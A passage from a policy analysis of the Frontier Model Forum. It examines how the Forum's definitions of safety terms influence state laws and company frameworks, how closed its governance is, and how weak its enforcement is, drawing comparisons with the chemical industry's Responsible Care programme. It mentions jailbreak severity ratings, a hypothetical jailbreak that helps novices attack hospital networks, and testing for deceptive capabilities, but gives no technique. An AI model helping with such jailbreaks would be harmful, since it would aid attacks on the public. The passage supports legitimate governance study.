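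Such evidence would help but would not be conclusive. American courts treat industry custom as relevant to reasonable care, but an entire industry can be careless. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them.

According to *Trust but Verify*, California's framework inspired New York's, which now resembles it. Illinois has followed too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. Lawmakers have therefore taken a good deal from the developers, but mostly the general structure of a safety framework, which METR and Anthropic introduced before the Forum published anything about it. If the New York and Illinois laws also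 refer to industry-consensus best practices, the Forum has the same limited opportunity for influence there as in California.

The EU's code of practice leaves the Forum less room to interpret terms because it defines many of them itself. The code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that write frameworks to satisfy it promise "state-of-the-art" evaluations and methods, and somebody still has to judge what the state of the art is. The Forum's technical reports on current practice would be useful evidence, but the European Commission, which enforces the Act, could accept or ignore them.

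Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting, drawing on best practices that emerge from industry commitments, and hold companies to the result. An agency would then decide which of the Forum's readings to make binding. Anthropic has asked for a looser arrangement, in which legal standards "can adapt as consensus best practices emerge". Under such a law, whoever announced the consensus would have considerable influence over what the law required.

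### A citation that came and went

xAI, which makes the Grok models, does not belong to the Forum, so its use of the Forum's work is better evidence of outside influence than a member's would be. xAI (2025) wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with SB 53. In it, the company refers to a risk framework from NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and to "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum (e.g., red-teaming protocols)". These match the statute's three categories in order: national standards, international standards and industry consensus. At least one company outside the Forum, then, apparently thought that its work could fill the third.

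The sentence doesn't name a Forum document or adopt a meaning from one. The only Forum publication with "red teaming" in its title is the 2023 brief explaining the concept. xAI wrote that it reviews these standards and practices annually and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards, but it gave no example of a change that came from a Forum practice.

xAI's thresholds do not follow the Forum's either. The company would accept the risk of deploying a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. This threshold measures how well the safeguards work, whereas the Forum's biosafety threshold concerns how much a model could help a novice.

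xAI does share one idea with the Forum. It looks for "bottlenecks", the critical steps in an attack where a model's help would matter most. But it uses them to decide where to put filters, while in the Forum's account assessors use them to judge capability. For the biological and chemical steps, it credits collaboration with experts at SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC.

xAI (2026), in a version effective from 30 June, still refers to NIST and ISO but no longer cites the Forum. Its footnotes credit the EU code for terminology and for the choice of four main risk domains: CBRN, cyber, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI gave no reason for dropping the Forum, and the change may only reflect redrafting for European regulators. Still, a company that relied on the Forum for the meaning of important terms would probably have kept the reference.

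Other companies outside the Forum may regard it differently. METR's list of twelve published safety policies includes those of five such companies (Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA).

### Members' own definitions

OpenAI helped found the Forum, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code, names the Forum only once, as an example of the industry bodies whose feedback the company uses, where appropriate, in assessing risks. xAI credited the Forum when discussing standards, whereas OpenAI credits ISO, NIST, METR's original proposal for safety policies and unnamed "industry best practices".

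OpenAI also kept its own biological threshold. Its framework postdates SB 53, so OpenAI wrote it at least four months after the Forum published its biosafety wording. As in OpenAI's earlier framework, the middle of the three tiers concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with the tools of 2021, rather than with the Forum's "other available resources". In the cyber table, the middle tier covers help to "small organizations", which could consist entirely of experts, while the Forum's wording covers people with limited expertise.

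OpenAI treats some outside definitions differently. It will not update its report on a model if the model counts as similarly safe or safer "under Appendix 2.2 of the Code of Practice". Whether a model qualifies depends on what the appendix says, so OpenAI has adopted the appendix's meaning as well as citing it.

The treatment of severe harm is similar. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's compliance document uses the same figures but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries. The company's separate Preparedness Framework keeps its own, far higher minimum. Neither document includes the Forum's example of tens of billions of dollars.

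It is less clear how far Google treats the Forum's readings as authoritative. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is "informed by the broader conversation" about such frameworks, which could include the Forum, METR and many others. But Google has continued to revise its own terms. Google DeepMind (2025) "sharpened" its definitions of critical capability levels, its name for the thresholds that call for the strictest measures, and in April 2026 it added a category called tracked capability levels. Anthropic begins the main text of its July 2026 policy with a section of its own recommendations for industry-wide safety.

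The Forum's discussions may influence members without being cited, and companies can use different labels for the same idea, so this evidence doesn't show that members ignore the Forum. But these members still define their own terms. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions the Forum as one of several standards efforts to which the company contributes, alongside an ISO committee and a consortium led by NIST.

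### Wording that spread between companies

The OpenAI and xAI frameworks clearly share some language. Both have sections titled "Systemic risk analysis" and "Systemic risk acceptance determination". In the latter, two consecutive sentences about residual risk are identical in both documents, including the words "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework sets out those tiers in detail, but xAI's has none.

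Most likely, xAI's drafters worked from OpenAI's text or both companies used a common source. Either way, xAI, which is not a Forum member, now gives the same account of how to accept risk as OpenAI, which is, and neither company credits the Forum for it. This looks like a crude form of customary authority. xAI even kept a reference to tiers that its framework lacks, so the wording has spread further than the practice it describes.

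### What the Forum has told governments

The Forum's publications list includes five public comments, all responding to requests from the US federal government. They show what the Forum wanted officials to write, and sometimes whom it regarded as the better authority.

In September 2024 the Forum commented on NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. NIST told developers in the draft to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with "alternative resources", including other AI models. In *FMF Response to Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Models, NIST Report 800-1* (2024), the Forum endorsed the comparison and asked whether it was meant as a "marginal risk" approach, which counts only the danger a model adds to what already exists. The Forum thought this approach was right for threats such as biological weapons, but suggested that absolute risk may be the better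 measure for harms such as bias, where the first question is whether a system is biased at all.

The Forum also asked what kind of outside expertise counts as relevant, and for biology it suggested people with doctorates and laboratory experience. It wanted NIST to warn that publishing too much about a test can help attackers or contaminate future training data, and it proposed releasing only some test questions. It also asked for a clearer distinction between a model and the system built around it, because filters and other additions can make the system behave differently from the model alone.

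On several of these points, the Forum was asking NIST to interpret NIST's own draft. Even for "marginal risk", it quoted a definition from another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). This makes the Forum's influence hard to trace. If NIST later wrote about marginal risk, it might have taken the term from the NTIA, and NIST's draft already contained the idea. A change that only the Forum had requested would be better evidence of its influence.

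A year later, when NIST was preparing a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the Forum asked for recognition of its members' whole approach. *FMF Comment on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argues that safety frameworks are a "novel risk management instrument" whose tests often involve far more sophisticated threat modelling than tests of other AI. If NIST wrote this into the standard, it would choose the wording, and an industry description would gain NIST's authority as part of a national standard. SB 53 names national standards separately from industry practice.

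A more direct route opened in May 2026, when INCITS, a standards developer accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), began a project called Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement and was due to moderate a session on it at ANSI's July summit. The Forum is therefore well placed to argue for its readings. But a finished standard could define "threshold" or "evaluation" differently, and companies would have good reason to prefer that definition because it would come from a formal process open to outsiders.

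Meserole made a larger claim for the Forum in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, where he said it had "pioneered novel risk management practices and standards for frontier AI". He drew on the Forum's publications for several points, including a brief published only the day before. The brief divides the security of AI agents into four layers: the model, the software harness around it, the environment where it runs and the tools it can use.

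He did not ask Congress to adopt these definitions. He said he would inform the debate without advocating particular policies, and he pointed legislators to NIST and INCITS for standards. The invitation shows that the subcommittee considered the Forum worth hearing, which is a modest sign of persuasive authority, but testifying at a hearing gives a witness's definitions no legal force.

### The International AI Safety Report

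The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its listed industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so five of the Forum's six members commented on the report as individual companies. The Forum itself is not among the listed reviewers from industry or civil society.

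The report's purpose also limits how much it could strengthen the Forum's readings. It summarises evidence, makes no specific policy recommendations and has its own glossary. Citing a Forum paper on testing methods would show that its writers found the paper informative, not that they accepted the Forum's view of what a company promised at Seoul. Bengio and colleagues also draw a more cautious conclusion from the spread of safety frameworks. They count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and observe that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary. The Forum had seen a growing consensus in a similar count.

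### Where the Forum's meanings stand

The Forum has discouraged people from treating its texts as settled, calling them preliminary or a snapshot. But provisional texts can gain great authority when people need a common rule and have no other. For example, engineers built the internet largely on documents called "Requests for Comments". The Forum also wants to guide companies, and its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* states an aim to "establish best practices" for developing safety frameworks.

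Its standing varies from term to term.

| Term | The Forum's meaning | Evidence that others act on it | A meaning from a public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or catastrophic risk | At least CBRN and cyber risks, with no agreed figure for the harm | OpenAI uses SB 53's figures for legal compliance and its own elsewhere | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in SB 53 |
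| Significant help to a novice | A meaningful cut in the expertise, resources or time that an attacker needs | Members' thresholds resemble it, but the Forum derived it from them | None in SB 53, which lets developers define their thresholds |
| A model similar enough to an older one to need less testing | Comparison with a previously evaluated model | OpenAI uses the EU code's rule when deciding whether to update a model report | "Similarly safe", with strict conditions, in the EU code |
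| Severity of a jailbreak | Four categories in Version 1.0 | Executives of five companies have praised it | None in SB 53 |

The Forum's definition of a term has little practical effect on a company that must satisfy one set by a legislature or regulator. The Forum has more room to influence the threshold for help to novices, because SB 53 lets developers choose their own and the Forum has offered wording for one. But its members were already using similar thresholds, and Anthropic has since moved away from the Forum's wording.

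The jailbreak scale has the best chance of becoming customary. Companies and officials needed one during the dispute over Claude Fable 5, and several members worked on it before the Forum released it. It may face competition, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Executives' praise in a launch announcement is weak evidence that others will adopt the scale. Stronger evidence would be a developer outside the Forum publishing a Version 1.0 rating for a jailbreak of its own model, or a government agency using a rating to decide whether a model should stay online.

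## Who writes the Forum's readings and who can contest them

If the jailbreak scale becomes customary, people outside the Forum will have to work with definitions its members wrote, some of which will contain mistakes. How easily anyone can correct those mistakes depends on who controls the text and whether the Forum has to answer outside objections.

### Who can join

Under the membership criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's website in 2024, a company must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them. It needs a safety review process that can delay or suspend a model's release, and it must support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and contribute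 money for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify with a model that trails the current leaders. The Forum chose this definition to admit more companies than the few leaders, but universities, testing organisations and most small developers still cannot realistically qualify.

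The criteria don't specify who decides on applications. According to the Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces, voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members". The sentence answers a question on the form about choosing the board, so "members" may mean board members rather than members of the Forum. Existing members probably control admission under either reading, because their representatives fill the board. An applicant may therefore have to satisfy its competitors about its safety record before it can help define good safety practice.

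### Who oversees the Forum and who pays

Each member company appoints one director to the Frontier Model Forum's board. The Forum's annual report for 2024–2025 lists six directors, one from each company, and most of them work in policy, governance or public affairs. The board oversees Meserole, the executive director.

The announcement of the jailbreak framework's release includes praise from three of those directors: Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Unless they had left the board by November 2026, they were endorsing the work of an organisation they oversaw.

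The Forum counted four of its five voting directors as "independent" on its tax return. The US tax authority uses that word for directors whom the organisation doesn't pay and who have no significant business dealings with it. A director can meet the definition while working full-time for a company whose promises the Forum interprets.

Members' dues supplied all but $1,096 of the Forum's revenue in the year to June 2024. Revenue was $2 million that year and $3 million the next, which would fit an equal fee of $500,000 from four companies and then six, but neither the tax return nor the annual report states the fee. The Forum spent about $1 million in its first year, while it was still writing its governing documents, and a fifth of that went on legal fees.

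The Forum's founders originally planned a formal role for outsiders. *Our purpose*, from the 2023 launch, promised to set up an advisory board within months to help guide the Forum's priorities. In 2024, the Forum's *Our mission* page still promised a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society. By September 2026, the page no longer mentioned one.

### From workstream to publication

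The Forum has four workstreams, on biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. In the biology workstream, it hosted bi-monthly meetings of a working group that included internal and external biosafety experts. These meetings informed three issue briefs, including the one that set out the biosafety threshold.

The frameworks workstream also draws on members and outside experts. The Forum says the workstream's documents appear "following careful review", but it doesn't explain who writes the first draft, who reviews it, or whether one company can block a text that the other five support.

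The Forum doesn't publish drafts, votes, dissents or the advice it receives from outside experts. It confirmed on its tax return that it documents its board and committee meetings, but it doesn't publish the minutes either.

Without these records, an outsider can't tell a compromise from an agreement. For example, the biosafety threshold covers help to people with limited expertise, although three members also watch for help to trained experts. Perhaps all six companies thought the narrower threshold was better. Perhaps three wanted to include experts and gave way, or a biologist in the working group warned against leaving experts out. The published brief is consistent with all of these possibilities, but each would give a regulator different reasons to trust the threshold.

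### How outsiders take part

Outside experts can influence a text early, but only if the Forum consults them. The Forum also holds public events. At the February 2025 summit in France, for example, ten panellists discussed the components of safety frameworks and the prospects for global standards. Such events let people air disagreements but give them no part in drafting.

The public comment period on the jailbreak framework is more open, since anyone can email feedback to the Frontier Model Forum until 21 December 2026. The Forum has promised to review the feedback "in consultation with our members" and to include "relevant input" in an updated version.

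This promise leaves most of the procedure undecided. The Forum hasn't said whether its staff or its members will judge what is relevant, or whether a single member can veto a change. It also hasn't promised to publish the comments, give reasons for rejecting them or release the new version by a set date. Suppose ten researchers write that the scale underrates jailbreaks that help novices, and the members' security teams disagree. The members may be right, but the researchers might learn the outcome only by comparing the two versions and might never learn the reason.

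The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, handled comments more openly when it revised its policy on technical standards. It received more than 80 comments on its proposal and published the final text with a summary of the main objections, its answers and the changes it made in response (OMB, 2016).

### The five marks of a consensus standards body

That policy, Circular A-119, is also the source of the usual test for private standards bodies. It directs federal agencies to prefer "voluntary consensus standards" to standards the government writes for itself, and it lists five attributes a body's process must have for its standards to qualify.

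The Forum has never claimed to be such a body, and the circular doesn't prevent it from publishing whatever it likes. But it is still fair to apply the test to the Forum's readings, because the circular counts "the definition of terms" as a type of standard. OMB also advises agencies to look harder at standards that rest on less objective factors. Deciding how much help to an attacker is "meaningful" requires a value judgement, whereas a rule for counting successful attacks in a test is mostly empirical.

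| Mark | What the circular requires | What the Forum offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | A transparent process that interested parties can join without discrimination | Membership for large developers, consultation with some experts, and public comment on the jailbreak framework | Not met in general, partly met for the jailbreak framework |
| Balance of interests | Meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating | A board of AI developers' representatives | Not met |
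| Due process | Public procedures, notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to other people's objections, and an impartial way to resolve conflicts | Time to study Version 1.0 and comment on it | Not met |
| Appeals process | Impartial handling of procedural appeals | No published process | Not met |
| Consensus | General agreement, after fair and open consideration of objections | Agreement among members, reached in private | Met among members at most |

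A comment period that begins only after Version 1.0 is late, but it still earns partial credit for openness because of a change OMB made to its proposal. The proposal would have required opportunities to take part "at all stages", but OMB dropped those words after many commenters objected to the burden.

Standards bodies apply these criteria in different ways. Contreras (2019) observes in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* that the criteria have no generally accepted definition. Balance, however, has a numerical benchmark. ANSI (2021), which accredits American standards developers, gives the historical rule that no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a group deciding a safety standard. AI developers hold all six seats on the Forum's board, so the Forum would have to add twelve directors from elsewhere to reduce their share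 to a third.

ANSI's rule applies to the group that approves a standard, which may not be the board in the Forum's case. The rule also lets interest categories vary with the subject, so the Forum could point out that Amazon and Microsoft are cloud providers as well as developers. The board would still be unbalanced, because all six companies have made safety promises that the readings interpret, and nobody on the board represents the people those promises are meant to protect.

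The Forum comes closest to meeting the consensus criterion. The circular doesn't require unanimity, and six companies that meet regularly may well agree on most of what they publish. But OMB's definition of consensus also covers how a body treats objections, and the Forum discloses nothing about how it handles them.

### What an appeal would add

The Forum has not published an appeal procedure for any of its documents. Such a procedure would let someone affected by a reading have it reviewed by a person who did not write it.

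Anyone who disagrees with the Forum's reading of a term can send it a comment, but the Forum can ignore it. Publishing a rival reading doesn't require the Forum's cooperation, though it leaves the Forum's text unchanged. FAR.AI published one in July 2026, a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" released alongside *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and built entirely from defences that developers already use in their products. An official who finds the Forum too vague about adequate safeguards can now use FAR.AI's standard instead.

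A lawsuit puts the dispute before an independent judge, but the judge decides whether anyone broke the law, which may have little to do with whether a definition is sound. Contreras (2019) describes a suit by NSS against AMTSO, which develops standards for testing anti-malware products. AMTSO asked the court to dismiss some of the claims on the grounds that it was a standards developer. In June 2019 the US Department of Justice intervened to argue that whether AMTSO qualified as one was still in question, because the relevant statute requires the same five marks. That argument concerned AMTSO's procedures, so winning it would not have shown whether its testing standards were good.

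### A disputed jailbreak rating

Suppose an independent researcher finds a jailbreak that helps novices break into hospital networks. The model's developer, a Forum member, uses Version 1.0 to rate the jailbreak as minor and postpones the repair. The researcher thinks the rating is far too low. In a second case, a small developer thinks that a larger competitor has rated a jailbreak of its model too high, and it is losing customers as a result. They have these options:

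1. They can ask whoever made the rating for the score in each category and the evidence behind it. The Forum's announcement doesn't require the assessor to answer.
2. They can rate the jailbreak themselves and publish the result. For the researcher this is awkward. Publishing the technique would let others check the rating, but it would also make the jailbreak easier to discover, which is one of the things the scale measures. If the researcher keeps the technique secret, readers have to take the new rating on trust.
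3. They can write to the Forum before 21 December. The Forum has asked for comments on the framework, so it might change a rule in the next version, but it hasn't offered to review individual ratings.
4. The small developer can apply to join the Forum, if its model is good enough and it can afford the fee. With one seat among seven, it could take part in writing the next version. The researcher can't join.
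5. They can go to the government, which acted on reports of the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak. But those reports, according to CNAS, concerned work by company researchers, and a lone researcher might struggle to get the same attention. Officials can also restrict a model without deciding whether anyone's rating was correct.
6. They can sue, if they can identify a legal wrong and pay for a lawyer. The small developer might argue that a competitor had made false statements about its product. The researcher probably has no claim, because a low rating of someone else's model hasn't injured them.

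No independent person is required at any point to decide whether the rating is right. A member with the same complaint would have better options, because it could raise the matter in a working group or through its director, and the Forum would consult it about everyone else's comments.

Meeting all five marks would not fully solve the researcher's problem. The circular requires appeals only on procedure, so the researcher could complain that an assessor had ignored the evidence, but not that the assessor had weighed it badly. Correcting a wrong score would take a second assessment by people outside the company, who would need access to the technique and would have to give written reasons by a deadline. The Forum needs assessors anyway for its planned tests of the framework, and it could send disputed jailbreaks to some of them at little extra cost.

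### The case for a closed group

A small group of developers can work quickly. The Forum's Version 1.0 came only about four months after Anthropic's draft severity scale. A balanced committee with formal notice periods would probably have taken longer, and companies would have kept rating jailbreaks by their own private methods in the meantime.

Engineers are also more likely to discuss their own failures if critics and journalists aren't in the room. Some of what they discuss is dangerous, such as working jailbreaks and some biology test results, and attackers could learn it if anyone could attend. Meserole told Congress that the Forum keeps its information-sharing channel private.

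Closed membership may produce stricter readings. The Forum requires members to have a process that can delay a model's release, and a group open to every developer would have to negotiate with companies that reject the idea. OMB itself allows for less formal bodies by letting agencies use standards from outside the consensus process where no suitable consensus standard exists. Many of its commenters wanted that flexibility, especially for emerging technologies.

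These are good reasons to hold meetings in private and to keep some evidence secret, but they don't justify hiding the voting rules, which contain no jailbreaks. Speed is also a weak argument against appeals, because they would begin only after publication. Candour is a better reason to withhold dissents, because companies might stop objecting if their competitors could quote them. But the Forum could publish the main objections without naming the companies that raised them.

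## What happens when a member ignores a reading

A fair procedure for writing readings does little good if members can ignore the results without consequence. No document the Forum has published gives it the power to audit, rebuke, suspend or expel a member, and its public record contains no statement that a member fell short. Members face informal pressure from one another and from outsiders, but research on the chemical industry suggests that such pressure often, though not always, fails.

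### What the Forum can do to a member

The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria cover admission, but they don't provide for a later check that a member's safety reviews can still delay a release, or for removing a company that has stopped doing reviews. The Forum's annual report describes workstreams, research grants and information-sharing, but no person or committee that monitors members' conduct. The bylaws may let the board expel a member, as those of many associations do, but outsiders can't take reassurance from a power that hasn't been published.

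The news items on the Frontier Model Forum's website from April 2024 to February 2026 were about grants, new members, reports and progress on information-sharing, and none of their titles suggests criticism of a member. The Forum had at least one occasion to criticize a member, because Anthropic rewrote its policy soon after the Forum's cyber report and by July had no cyber threshold in its table. If the Forum objected, it did so privately. It had a good excuse for saying nothing, because it had offered its cyber thresholds partly as a description of what members did.

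A clearer case would be a member company that sold a model worldwide after testing it only in English, against the advice in the Forum's multilingual brief. Nobody at the Forum appears to be responsible for catching this. Another member that noticed could raise the matter in a working group, and the company could reply that the brief doesn't name the languages to test. The Forum has no published next step if the company then refuses to act.

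Expulsion would be awkward even if the bylaws allow it. The other companies' directors would be judging a competitor, which carries legal risk under antitrust law. If all six members pay the same fee, the Forum would also lose a sixth of its revenue. An expelled company could go on building models as before.

### Peers, reputation and lost information

Peer pressure is probably the Forum's strongest tool. Specialists from the member companies meet regularly, and someone whose employer had skipped a test would have to explain why to people who know enough to judge the excuse. But those people work for companies with lapses of their own, and outsiders can't see whether the conversation took place.

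A lapse damages a company's reputation only if somebody discovers and publishes it. So far, other organizations have done more of this than the Forum. The Future of Life Institute compares the safety practices of named developers, and FAR.AI has published the results of attacking four developers' safeguards.

The other members might also stop sharing information with a company that ignores a reading. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limited the arrangement to member firms. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

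But this would be a perverse punishment, because a company that no longer hears about new jailbreaks will take longer to fix them, which would also harm its users and the public. The other members would also stop learning from the company. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. That is good for safety, but it makes membership less valuable and expulsion less of a threat.

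Meserole described the arrangement to Congress as a voluntary "side agreement", so its rules may be separate from those of membership. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members will enforce it.

A little arithmetic shows why detection matters as much as punishment. Suppose that following a reading costs a company *c*, that others discover a breach with probability *p*, and that discovery costs the company *L*. A company that cares only about money will follow the reading if

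*p* × *L* > *c*

In an invented example, a delayed launch costs a company $40 million, being caught ignoring the reading costs it $100 million, and one breach in five is discovered. The expected loss from ignoring the reading is $20 million, so the company ignores it. If an auditor raises the chance of discovery to one in two, the expected loss rises to $50 million and the company complies, although the penalty is the same. Many people at these companies care about safety for its own sake, but the Forum neither looks for breaches nor attaches a known cost to them.

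### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without sanctions on a much larger scale. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care, which had ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

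Responsible Care's written rules were stricter than anything the Forum has published. Companies had to adopt the programme to belong to the association. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent in the results, signed by the chief executive. The association said it would expel any company that persistently departed from the programme. But it did not require outside verification of the assessments, and a decade later it had expelled no one for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no real enforcement behind it.

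The codes also required effort rather than results. Companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but the code didn't specify how large the reduction should be, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires factories above a certain size to file every year. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, rising to 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

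A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A facility's emissions in a year were

*E* = Σ *wₖeₖ*

where *eₖ* is the number of pounds of chemical *k* released and *wₖ* is its weight. They took the weights from the amounts that oblige a company to report an accidental spill. The limit is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the former counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry. This prevented a large factory from looking dirty merely because it was large.

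Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In the main comparisons, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what their size and sector would predict. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies and between facilities, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Significance is hard to reach in that test because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the programme had made its members worse, but they were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

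The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. It improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before. One possible explanation is that the programme drew critics' attention to companies outside it. Another is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also left out accidents and much else that the codes covered.

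King and Lenox describe two ways a programme like this can go wrong. Companies with poor records may join to hide among better ones. Members may also adopt the codes on paper without following them, since membership already makes them look responsible. If something later goes wrong, they can point to their membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice.

### What later studies found

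Two later studies of Responsible Care used a different method to account for companies choosing whether to join. They looked for outside factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect the outcome being measured. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that the programme was counterproductive. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation improved safety.

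This second result matters because it comes from the years before the programme required all its members to get outside certification, so self-regulation seems to have achieved something with hardly any sanctions. A plausible reason is that accidents cost companies money even when nobody punishes them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the losses at $3 billion to $5 billion a year across the US industry in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Following its peers' advice on preventing explosions saves a company money, but following their advice on reducing emissions may only add to its costs.

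The industry eventually tightened Responsible Care. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox still credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that in 2005 Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for every participant.

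King became more optimistic about Responsible Care after changes to the programme. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that participants had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic chemicals. He also reported that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern about the dangers of chemical production. Investors would have welcomed that reassurance whether or not the dangers had fallen, so an industry can profit from a safety programme that has not yet improved safety.

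### From 160 companies to six

Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes, most of the Forum's readings describe what a company should do (test, add layers of safeguards, keep a framework) without specifying the result it must achieve. Both programmes also protect a shared reputation. AI developers have reason to worry that one company's disaster will bring regulation on all of them, and they can respond either by reducing the danger or by persuading the public that they have it under control.

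Several differences favour the Forum. Six companies can watch one another more easily than 160, and each has so much at stake in the industry's future that it may be willing to act without waiting for the rest. The Forum also asks for evidence of a safety record before it admits a company, which should keep out some that would join only to appear responsible. The public would also know whose chatbot had helped with an attack, whereas it hardly distinguished one chemical company from another.

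The accident studies suggest that members will follow some readings without the threat of sanctions. If a jailbreak is likely to embarrass a company or get its model taken offline, the company has its own reasons to follow advice on finding and fixing jailbreaks. Readings that call for a long delay, or for safeguards that annoy paying customers, are more like the pollution codes, and members are most likely to neglect them if there are no sanctions.

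Outsiders have a much harder time finding this out about AI companies. King and Lenox used comparable figures that thousands of factories had to publish by law, while AI companies report their tests in different ways and choose many of the details themselves. Even with perfect data, six members would be too few for a similar statistical comparison.

The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may be a closer match in size. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But its members faced less competition than AI developers do, and it could turn to a government regulator. INPO twice passed its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could rely on peer pressure because everyone knew the regulator might step in. King and Lenox suggested that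 self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders are now planning a body that could supply some of those outsiders. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea of an American standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the brokerage firms that fund it, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

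The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes his plan. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to go through it before deploying a frontier model in the United States.

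The Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Companies wanted more predictable treatment after the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and government requests that led OpenAI to significantly change its model Sol before release. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal.

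In mid-September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies were working on the idea. But the federal part had stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). By 24 September the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

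| | The Forum | Hassabis's proposal, July | The Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | None | Federal | None |
| Main task | Explaining terms and practices, sharing information | Testing models before release | Setting standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
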